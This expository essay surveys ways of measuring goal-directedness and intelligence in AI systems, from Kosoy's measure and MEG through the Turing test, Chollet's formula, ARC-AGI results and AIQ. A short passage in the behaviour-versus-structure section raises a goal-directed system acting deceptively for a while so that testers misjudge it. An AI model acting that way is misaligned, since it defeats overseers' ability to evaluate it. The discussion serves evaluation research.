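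The condition covers every policy that does as well as the observed one, because a program could choose between equally good moves by some elaborate rule. This would make its policy more complex without winning it more games. A simpler policy would do as well, so the rule adds nothing to g.

There appears to be a loophole, because "Do whatever best achieves U" is a complete description of a policy and is hardly longer than U. Kosoy addresses this by counting computation as well as length. C includes the logarithms of the time and memory needed to run the policy and to prepare it, each multiplied by a chosen weight. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. She later noticed that a version using length alone also works, because no computer program can carry out the best policy for the standard prior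 used in that version.

If the goal and prior are fixed, g is essentially optimisation power with policies as the outcomes. Kosoy points out that changing the reference machine shifts g by at most a constant. This improves on universal intelligence, but the constant may be large, so differences of a few bits mean little.

The measure is a proposal rather than a working test. Kosoy listed how much computation it takes to calculate g as an open problem. She also conjectured that sufficiently intelligent policies have well-defined goals, but thinks her formal statement of this is probably false. A critic pointed out that two different utility functions can have the same best policy, in which case no amount of observed behaviour is enough to distinguish them. Kosoy replied that she aims to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, and that it may not matter for this purpose which of the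 two functions is right.

### Goals as predictions

Kosoy's idea that a goal should be an efficient description of behaviour resembles an earlier idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He called the last the intentional stance. In his view, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably in many situations. Someone who knows that a chess program plays well and aims to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without reading its code. Assuming that a rock wants to lie still doesn't improve on the predictions physics already gives.

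*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure of how far a system is pursuing a goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In its simplest example, a mouse can see cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To measure how far the mouse is pursuing the cheese, a tester chooses a decision (which way the mouse goes), a target (whether it gets the cheese) and a utility function (+1 for cheese, −1 for none). The tester then models cheese-seekers of every level of competence. Each model gets the cheese a certain share of the time and is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid building in any other assumptions about the mouse.

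For a single decision, these models choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, mistakes become rarer. The score is

MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)],

where p(action) is the probability the model gave to what the mouse actually did, and n is the number of available actions. The best model here also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss gets −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Scores add up over a series of decisions, because longer tasks can supply more evidence.

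A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since β can be negative. The unlabelled chess program could likewise score highly for losing consistently. MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the system does better or worse than chance, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark the systems that do worse.

With MEG, a tester avoids trivial goals by choosing a suitable target. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so the target has to be something outside the system, such as where the mouse ends up. The rock scores zero for any target it cannot influence. The researchers think it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes, because that text consists of the model's own actions. They note that one could instead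 penalise complex utility functions, roughly as Kosoy does.

The researchers tried the measure, MEG, in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it one extra square up. The researchers extended the goal from one square to four and worked out the best policy for each version. They then calculated MEG both for the actual reward and for whichever utility function a neural network found to predict the policy best.

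| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it, because a larger goal is easier to reach, although the score rises slightly at four squares. The fitted score stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal made up of only those squares predicts the policy better than the full goal does. With one square, the fitted score is lower than the actual one because the fitting procedure guarantees only a lower bound. The goal that best predicts an agent's behavior can therefore differ from the one its designers gave it, even when the agent carries out the designers' goal perfectly.

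In another experiment, agents acted at random some of the time. With 10 per cent random actions, MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the fitted function. With 50 per cent, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9. The gap between the actual reward and the fitted function may come from the way MEG models mistakes. MEG's model treats mistakes that lose more reward as rarer, but these agents made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere.

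High goal-directedness does not require much intelligence. A simple reflex could take a mouse to a piece of cheese every time. A chess program that always captures the most valuable piece within reach is strongly directed towards winning material but plays badly. Incompetence can also hide a goal, since a program that has the goal of winning but blunders constantly looks much like one that plays at random.

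A tester who records only whether a system reaches its assigned goal can miss other influences on its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square. On a grid that also contained a key with nothing to unlock, the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. On another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

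Arghal and colleagues also describe a way to separate goals from ability. Everitt and colleagues (2025) first estimated what a language model could do on the relevant parts of a task, then measured how fully it used those abilities. They found that goal-directedness measured this way differs from performance.

### Measuring intelligence before goals

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, proposes measuring a system's intelligence first and then looking for its goal. She argues that scoring every machine by one fixed goal is like calling a machine that fills the world with paperclips stupid because it makes few staples. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both benefit from more energy. Theorists call aims that help with almost any final goal, such as getting more energy, convergent instrumental goals. Taylor roughly defines an agent's intelligence as the extent to which it tends to achieve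 these goals, so a tester can score the agent without knowing its final goal.

Taylor would recover an agent's goal by keeping its architecture fixed and asking which changes leave its intelligence the same. Whatever those changes alter is a candidate for the goal. In her example, an agent can go left or right from a starting point and then stays on that side for ever. It stores a value for each of the three places and moves to the higher-valued side. The values of left and right can be anything, but the value of the start has to equal the larger of the two. The goal therefore lies in the values of left and right, and changing only the value of the start would break the agent's reasoning without giving it a new goal. Adding a habit of digging ditches and filling them in again would not count as a change of goal either, because it would waste effort and lower the agent's intelligence.

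The second half of the method requires the tester to know the system's structure, including what the agent stores and how it uses it. Taylor acknowledges a different problem with the first half, which is that some goals discourage an agent from pursuing the instrumental ones. An impatient agent neglects to gather energy, and one that wants to die as soon as possible has no use for it. She doubts that anyone will easily find a description of agents in which goals and intelligence vary independently.

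A commenter objected that gathering resources makes sense only over several steps, so the definition barely applies to a system that answers a single question. The definition also has a problem in chess. Extra pieces help a program whose goal is to win, whether quickly or slowly, but are of little use to one whose goal is to lose against an opponent who is trying to win. If a tester treated gaining pieces as the convergent goal of chess, the unlabelled program would again look stupid. The tester no longer has to know the final goal, but still has to decide which range of final goals to consider.

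### Behaviour or structure

Kosoy and MacDermott define their measures by behaviour, though a tester might use a system's code to calculate them. Adam Shimi, who studies AI safety, argued that goal-directedness should be defined by behaviour alone. In his view, people want to know whether a machine pursues goals because they want to know whether it is safe and whether it can compete with other machines, and both depend only on what it does. If two systems behaved identically in every situation, calling only one of them goal-directed would not help predict safety or competitiveness. A lookup table and a planner with identical behaviour would therefore be equally goal-directed. Shimi still wanted researchers to study how systems work internally, but as a way to predict their behaviour.

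Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied with the example of anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps to predict whether they will throw a punch, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be tired and go to bed. Defining anger by behaviour would also miss angry people who only fantasise about punching someone, and would struggle with people who pretend to be angry. Shimi answered that if real and pretended anger led to the same actions in every possible situation, the difference would not matter to anyone trying to predict a punch.

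A different critic pointed out that even if safety depends only on behaviour, goals could be one of the causes of that behaviour, so the argument does not settle how to define goals. Shimi granted that his original argument probably failed, though he still wanted to give identical systems the same verdict.

Ngo's most practical example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through possible continuations with the help of neural networks. One of these networks can play very well without any search. An observer might find it hard to tell from their games which of the two was searching, but knowing this would help predict their moves in positions nobody had seen them play. He thought that systems that behave identically but reason quite differently were too remote from experience to guide the definition.

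In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi rejected the idea that only behaviour is useful for checking whether a system has goals. He thought that knowing the system's structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do, and he saw more value in considering what its training might have led it to believe. He still thought researchers need a clearer account of how goal-directed systems behave, because even a structural definition has to imply something about behaviour.

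A reader asked about deception, since a system with a goal could behave in almost any way for a while if that served its purpose. Shimi replied that the system must eventually pursue the goal in order to achieve it. That is reasonable as a claim about the system's complete behaviour, but testers never see all of it and may have to decide after a week. Ngo's position holds for the evidence testers do have, because facts about a system's structure can rule out some of the ways it might behave next.

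### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither kind of evidence can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with problem cases for MEG. If the maze contains no cheese, the mouse does as well by wandering at random as by following any other policy. The same is true if a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse, or if the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. These cases are less of a problem than they seem, because when every policy achieves the same utility, the only remaining model of a goal-seeker is the random one, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone case, but think that the black hole case depends on how the tester models the situation.

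Their objection about the precision of goals is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A tester can replace the cheese with olives to rule out one of these, but some more specific goal will always fit the results so far. The CliffWorld agents, which headed for only part of the goal they were given, are a small example. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent is perfectly rational and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can observe everything and design new environments at will. They doubt language models meet these conditions.

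Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that goals are hard to measure when several agents respond to one another. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to work out their strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A chess program always faces this problem. A tester can avoid it by fixing the opponent and treating it as part of the environment, but the resulting score applies only to games against that opponent.

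Working out a system's goal by examining its internal mechanisms is also difficult. Different mechanisms can serve the same goal, so what a tester learns from one system may not apply to another. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for anything yellow. To show the problem in practice, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers set by training), but it did no better than chance.

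Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks behaved differently, their weights must have differed in a way the classifier failed to detect. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the type of classifier may explain the failure, although both types they tried failed. Their result also concerns only the raw weights of small networks. Arghal and colleagues instead examined a language model's activity as it worked, and could decode approximate locations and some planned moves.

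Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, without assuming that an internal goal causes them. They admit that people may use the agents in ways that the simulations did not cover. An observer would still have to decide what the agent is persisting in.

They accept that existing measures may have practical value if researchers are open about their assumptions. Their case shows at least that a score for goal-directedness describes a system together with a choice of decisions, targets and environments. Dennett's view allows this, since several descriptions of a system's goals can predict its behaviour well. The score need not be subjective, however. Two testers who agree on the decisions, the target, the utility function and the environment will calculate the same MEG for the same policy, even if they disagree about the system's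 real goal.

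## How behavioural tests are designed

A tester who knows a system's goal and relies only on behavioural evidence must still decide who judges the responses, which tasks to set, what the system may know beforehand and how to combine the results into one score. A bad decision on any of these can let a system score well without having the ability the tester wanted to measure.

### People as judges

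A conversation can't be scored against a list of correct answers, so the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 relies on a human judge. In the standard version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, each claiming to be the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which.

For decades, no program passed the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition in which programs tried to fool expert judges, ended in 2020. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), its organisers never awarded the grand prize, which they had reserved for a system that passed robustly. GPT-4 later passed as human in 54 per cent of conversations, but in a version of the test with only one witness at a time. This version is easier because an interrogator with two witnesses can compare them directly and knows that exactly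 one is a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the two-witness version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each participant played eight five-minute rounds, four of them as interrogator. The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. In some rounds, two of the models had a "persona" prompt that told them to act like a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Jones and Bergen also delayed the machines' messages to imitate reading, thinking and typing.

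The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would choose the machine as the human half the time, so a machine passes if its share is not significantly below 50 per cent. Passing is easier in a small study. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of its 76 games (42 per cent) against Prolific workers. Random guessing would produce 32 wins or fewer about one time in ten, so this result does not prove that the workers could detect it. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed without relying on a small sample, because both groups of interrogators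 chose it significantly more often than the real people it played against.

The result also depends on who the judges are. LLaMa with the persona did much worse when the judges were undergraduates, and Jones and Bergen suggest that students could check whether a witness knew the campus slang and lunch spots.

The interrogators' questions are a bigger problem for treating the result as a measure of intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something that any AI should know was one of the most reliable signs of a human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because its replies were sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from a machine. The persona prompt raised the overall share of games in which GPT-4.5 was judged human from 36 to 73 per cent, although it instructed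 the model to act as if it knew less about the world.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is, and intelligence only indirectly. They add that simple tricks cannot explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person each time. That seems right for a five-minute chat. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already written in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the test measures humanity rather than intelligence and does not give a graded score. Chollet objects that it leaves the question to judges who have no clear definition of intelligence themselves.

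### Replacing one system with another

A tester can avoid relying on an interrogator's impression by stating in advance what counts as success. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis does this with his replacement test. Instead of trying to tell two systems apart, the tester checks whether one could take over the other's job. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, writes C[S](t) for the output of system S when it receives input t in a test context C, and P(t, y) for the statement that output y is a success on input t. System S₁ can replace S₂ if, for every possible input t,

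P(t, C[S₂](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S₁](t)).

In words, S₁ succeeds wherever S₂ does. The Turing test is a special case in which the inputs are questions, the outputs are answers and P stands for whatever criteria the interrogator applies.

The test also covers tasks without conversation, such as driving. The inputs are then the starting positions, speeds and destinations of several vehicles, and the outputs are the paths they take. P can require that no vehicles collide and that traffic keeps moving. The test assesses the fleet as a whole, because cars that each drive safely can still cause a traffic jam together.

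One system can replace another only if it solves every problem the other solves. Suppose one chess program solves 60 puzzles out of 100 and another solves 75, but the second misses five that the first solves. Neither program can replace the other, even though the second solves more. This strict condition makes sense for a self-driving car, since passengers would not want a car that crashes where a human driver would have coped. But it cannot rank most pairs of systems by intelligence.

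Because the condition covers every possible input, a tester can refute it with one failure but can almost never prove it. Sifakis notes that exhaustive testing works only for systems with no memory and a finite set of inputs. He also admits that some tasks, such as teaching or writing, may have no success criterion that anyone can state exactly. For these, the tester again needs a human judge.

### Tasks that nobody has prepared for

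A tester who can try only some inputs has to choose them well. Stuart Armstrong has argued that passing the Turing test is poor evidence of general intelligence in a system optimised to pass it.

Stored answers should not be enough to pass the Turing test, because there are far more possible conversations than anyone could prepare for. Armstrong doubted that the number of possible conversations is enough of a safeguard. He thought that a reasonably sophisticated algorithm with access to the millions of conversations people produce every hour might talk as well as a person without being able to do much else.

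Websites use CAPTCHAs, which are distorted letters that visitors must read, to keep out automated programs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe how programmers built specialised programs to read each new type, which forced designers to make the letters harder until people struggled with them too. These programs could pass a test that had once separated humans from machines, even though reading distorted letters was all they could do.

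Armstrong proposed defining a general intelligence as a system that does not perform stupidly in an environment that is new to it. The tester should not say what the test will be, and may change the rules or even cheat. The choice of task doesn't matter as long as it could have been anything, because then only a generally intelligent system could be confident of coping. For example, a tester could give our chess program a board with an extra column. A strong human player would adjust, but the program's opening book would be useless and its evaluation function might give nonsense.

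Several readers objected that humans would fail too. One imagined a world where whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again, and asked what use a definition is if nothing satisfies it. Another replied that people would notice the pattern and adapt. A third thought such exotic cases were unnecessary because people already fail at ordinary tasks, such as finding a typo in a web page's code.

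*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) reports that people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest point.

Armstrong accepted that people are stupid in many domains, but noted that groups of people with computers and enough time are much less so. He concluded that general intelligence is a matter of degree. This answers the objection, but if everyone fails somewhere, one stupid mistake proves little, so the tester has to find out how often and how badly each system fails.

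Other readers asked what "stupidly" means. Armstrong conceded that he had not yet defined it well, though he still saw "a germ of a good idea" in it. One reader suggested that it means failing to achieve a substantial part of one's explicit goals, but anyone with ambitious goals would look stupid by that standard. Chollet's example suggests a more workable definition, in which a system performs stupidly if it does worse than some trivial strategy.

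Another objection was that the Turing test already covers every practical problem, because an interrogator can raise any of them in conversation. The reply was that describing an action is often much easier than performing it. Armstrong admitted that his criteria were unfair to machines, particularly because he distrusted any skill that came from an added special-purpose module. He could not think of a method that would both recognise most intelligent systems and reject most imitations.

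His proposal also makes systems hard to compare. Two systems given different surprises have not taken the same test, and a surprise that the tester reuses may no longer be surprising.

### Drawing environments at random

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "anytime" test is one way to combine novelty with comparable scores. A tester draws environments at random from a very large, precisely defined class. Each system may face different environments, but the rule for drawing them stays the same. The environments work much like those in Legg and Hutter's theory.

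Legg and Hutter's weights are impractical for sampling. If a tester drew environments in proportion to those weights, a particular environment that took ten more bits to describe than another would come up about a thousand times less often, and most of the test would consist of trivial tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore give complex environments more weight. They also replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can calculate.

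They also restrict which environments qualify. Each environment has to discriminate between systems, so one that gives the same reward whatever the system does is useless. Each has to react immediately, because a tester learns little from a short session if the reward comes only at the end of a long game. The environments' expected scores have to be balanced. Otherwise, an environment that rewards almost any action would raise every system's total, and the tester could not sensibly add up results across environments.

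The test adapts its difficulty to the system. As a simplified example, suppose a tester has chess puzzles with difficulty levels from 1 to 10, starts at level 1, and moves up after each success and down after each failure. A beginner will soon alternate between levels 2 and 3, and a master between 8 and 9. Almost every puzzle is then close to the limit of what the player can do, where the tester learns most from the result. If the difficulty were random, the master would waste time on easy puzzles and the beginner on impossible ones.

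The test is called an anytime test because the tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. This also lets the same procedure test systems that are very slow or very fast, and very weak or very strong. The tester can measure a narrower ability by choosing a narrower class of environments. For instance, if actions affect only the rewards and not what the system observes, the test measures prediction without planning.

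Developers can prepare for a test even when its tasks are drawn at random. Chollet points out that some video-game benchmarks generate new levels automatically, and that developers who have the generator can produce unlimited practice levels. Once a system has practised on thousands of them, the next level from the same generator will contain little that is new. The problem shrinks as the test covers a wider class of environments, because preparing for a wide enough class is hard to distinguish from becoming generally capable.

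Pereyda and Holder (2025) argue in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* that when test environments are randomly generated from a very wide class, each one means little individually, so a tester cannot see which abilities a system lacks. They add that one such test used a hundred thousand environments, and that the programs behind them need not relate to real problems.

### What the system knows beforehand

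Giving two systems the same tasks may still mean comparing a beginner with an expert. Among people, skill at chess is a reasonable sign of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing how to play. Chollet argues that a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which would have worked for many other skills. We cannot assume that a machine that plays well used such an ability.

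Chollet describes two ways developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it any better at handling new problems. They can build in knowledge of the task, as programmers do when they give a chess program an opening book, or they can train the system on huge amounts of data. He imagines a system that stores a table of situations with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by copying the action from the most similar stored one. With enough data, this system could play any video game well. But more data would not improve its ability to generalise, which would depend on how it measures similarity.

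OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

One of Armstrong's readers had made a similar distinction between knowledge and adaptability. Knowledge is how many environments an agent has already adapted to, and adaptability is how quickly it learns to act well in a new one. Passing the Turing test requires a great deal of knowledge about human conversation, but the adaptability that produced this knowledge may have been the designer's rather than the machine's.

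### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills and expresses this definition as a formula. He distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. An algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system in his sense, and each trained network that plays one game is a skill program.

The formula depends on how much information about a solution the learner already has. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the task, and let H(S) be its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use X for free. The system's priors are then

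P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S),

which is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task barely affects P, so a system is not penalised for knowing a lot in general.

Experience, E, is the amount of new and relevant information the system receives in training, again as a share of H(S). Chollet sums it over the training steps. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in ten steps and a slow learner needs a hundred steps of the same lessons, the extra ninety steps count as experience only for the slow learner.

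Generalisation difficulty, GD, is how far the test differs from the training:

GD = H(S | best training program, initial system) ÷ H(S).

The best training program is the shortest one that does as well as possible in training. If it also succeeds in the test, generalization difficulty (GD) is zero. Chollet gives an example using points on a line. A learner sees that the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", which wrongly labels a new point at −0.1 false. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. A program that handles new cases can therefore need to be longer than one that only fits the training data.

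Chollet's measure of intelligence is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)].

θ is the required level of skill, ω is the value the tester places on reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of training course C. The sum covers only courses that bring the system to the required level, so a system that reaches it only some of the time gets a lower score.

Suppose two programs learn a chess variant to the same standard, the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits, ω and θ are both 1, and training always succeeds. The first program starts with 100 bits of the solution, receives another 600 in training, and has a gap of 300 bits between training and test, so it scores 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.43. The second starts with 500 bits built in by its developers, receives 400 more, and has a gap of 100 bits, so it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.11. By this measure the first program is almost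 four times as intelligent, although both play equally well.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can compute Υ. Chollet also accepts that the value of each task is the tester's choice. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he thinks machine intelligence should be measured against human intelligence and on tasks that matter to people. This is because he sees human intelligence as a specialised ability, much like physical fitness, which helps a person swim, climb and run but not survive on Venus.

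The treatment of priors is the weakest part of the formula. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a tester should control for, from built-in assumptions about how to learn, which he regards as part of intelligence. But P, the term for priors, counts everything in the initial system that shortens the solution. A learner that starts with a good general assumption, for example that game rules tend to be symmetrical, would therefore have a higher P. Chollet acknowledges that the line between the two kinds of prior is blurred.

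He draws practical rules from the theory that testers can follow without doing its calculations. A test should list the priors it assumes, and testers should compare only systems with similar priors. Neither the system nor its developers should know the test tasks in advance, and nobody should be able to generate unlimited practice material.

### The ARC-AGI series

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to follow these rules as far as possible. A task consists of a few pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only a basic grasp of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry, which people have from birth according to one theory in developmental psychology.

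The ARC Prize foundation, which now runs the series, calls the original set ARC-AGI-1 and has published two harder successors. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of them solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, where the player must explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of these games too.

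Most of the scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 5 November 2026 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

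Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost nothing to over 90 per cent in fourteen months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, although the last part of that rise involves scores obtained under different conditions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes both kinds of result.

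### Intelligence or preparation?

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. Because he said this before the scores rose, it deserves more weight than an explanation found afterwards. The games that determine the official scores are also hidden, which ARC Prize claims prevents anyone from memorising them.

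ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to Chollet's "experience" by counting how many actions a player needs. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra, with its reasoning preserved, beat this baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even when the machines solved the games.

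It attributed the earlier jump by Opus 5 to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated the games into algebraic notation and wrote out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. This is some evidence that Opus 5 was working out the rules rather than recalling them, although it could also have learned the technique from similar puzzles.

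Developers can learn what kind of games ARC-AGI-3 uses even though the test games are hidden, because ARC Prize published 25 games, as The Decoder noted at the launch. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and machines had already played more than a million games, and describes how ARC Prize staff downloaded and studied the models' recorded reasoning. A developer could build similar games and train a model on them. In Chollet's terms, this would raise the model's priors, and no one could detect this from its score or action count.

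Chollet also wrote that a system should not take a test if it has more extensive priors than the test assumes, but a language model trained on a vast amount of text has far more than the basic grasp of objects and numbers assumed here. The adults in the human baseline do too, but their extra knowledge matters less if the tasks really do not require it. It is harder to say whether a language model's extra knowledge matters.

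Small systems make the role of priors easier to see. CompressARC, which won one of the 2025 paper awards, has no prior training and learns from one puzzle at a time. According to ARC Prize, it solves about 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. It scores far below GPT-5.6 but also has far fewer priors and far less experience. Without figures for these in both systems, nobody can say which acquires skill more efficiently.

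Some models also perform very differently on the two tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 have nearly the same score on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small solved over four-fifths of ARC-AGI-2 and almost none of ARC-AGI-3. One explanation is that ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles measure a narrower ability because they do not require exploration. Another is that developers had much longer to prepare for them. The testing conditions may also have contributed, since The Decoder reports that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after each action. Under all three explanations, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor predictor of how a model would do on the next unfamiliar kind of problem.

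Memorised answers cannot easily explain the rise in scores. The best models now efficiently solve new problems of a familiar kind. It is unknown how much of this is due to preparation, because their developers have had time to study the format. The fairest comparison uses a new kind of test, published after the models were finished, which is close to what Armstrong wanted. ARC-AGI-3 provided such a comparison in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize is now considering what its next benchmark should test, and the first scores on that benchmark will be better evidence about current models than another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

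### Combining scores from different tasks

The simplest way to combine a system's results on several tests is to average them, but the average depends on which tests the tester included. Averaging ten similar chess tests with one language test would make a good chess program look generally intelligent. Pereyda and Holder try to correct for this by measuring how complex each test is and how much it differs from the others.

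Researchers have measured the complexity of a task by the size of the smallest neural network that can reach each level of performance. They train many networks of random sizes on the task, sort them by performance into thirty groups and take the smallest in each. The complexity of the task is the area under the curve that plots these smallest sizes against performance. If a network with 100 units of memory is enough for any score up to 50 per cent, and every higher score takes 1,000 units, the complexity is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 550.

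One way to measure how different two tasks are is to mix them in varying proportions and retrain a system on each mixture. Suppose the system scores 0.9 on one task alone and 0.7 on the other. If the tasks do not interfere with each other, it should score 0.8 on an equal mixture. If it scores only 0.6, the gap is 0.2. The dissimilarity is the area between the expected and actual scores over all proportions, which would be 0.1 if the gap shrank steadily to zero as the mixture approached either task alone.

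The two measures together define a point in a space for each task. The task's complexity sets the point's distance from the origin, and tasks that have little in common lie in different directions. Each point then moves towards the origin depending on the system's performance on that task, which is between 0 and 1. The Artificial Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all these points.

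In two dimensions, the volume is an area. Suppose a chess test lies at (1, 0) and an unrelated language test at (0, 1). A perfect system covers the whole triangle between these points and the origin, which has an area of 0.5. A system that scores 0.5 on chess and 0.8 on language covers 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If we add an easier chess test at (0.5, 0) and the system scores 1 on it, the resulting point is (0.5, 0), which is the same as its point for the first chess test. Its AIQ therefore does not change, but its average score rises from 0.65 to 0.77.

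Pereyda and Holder's test suite is a proof of concept. It contains four sets of images to classify and two versions of a problem in which a cart has to balance a pole. Most of these tasks are trivial for modern systems, but Pereyda and Holder chose them because it is intuitively clear which are similar and which are harder. Applying the method to the large models people now want to compare remains future work.

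The measured differences between tasks depend on the networks used. A large network might learn two quite different tasks without interference, and the method would then treat them as similar. The AIQ therefore depends on a tester's choices, much as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, though a tester can at least repeat the AIQ measurements with other networks.

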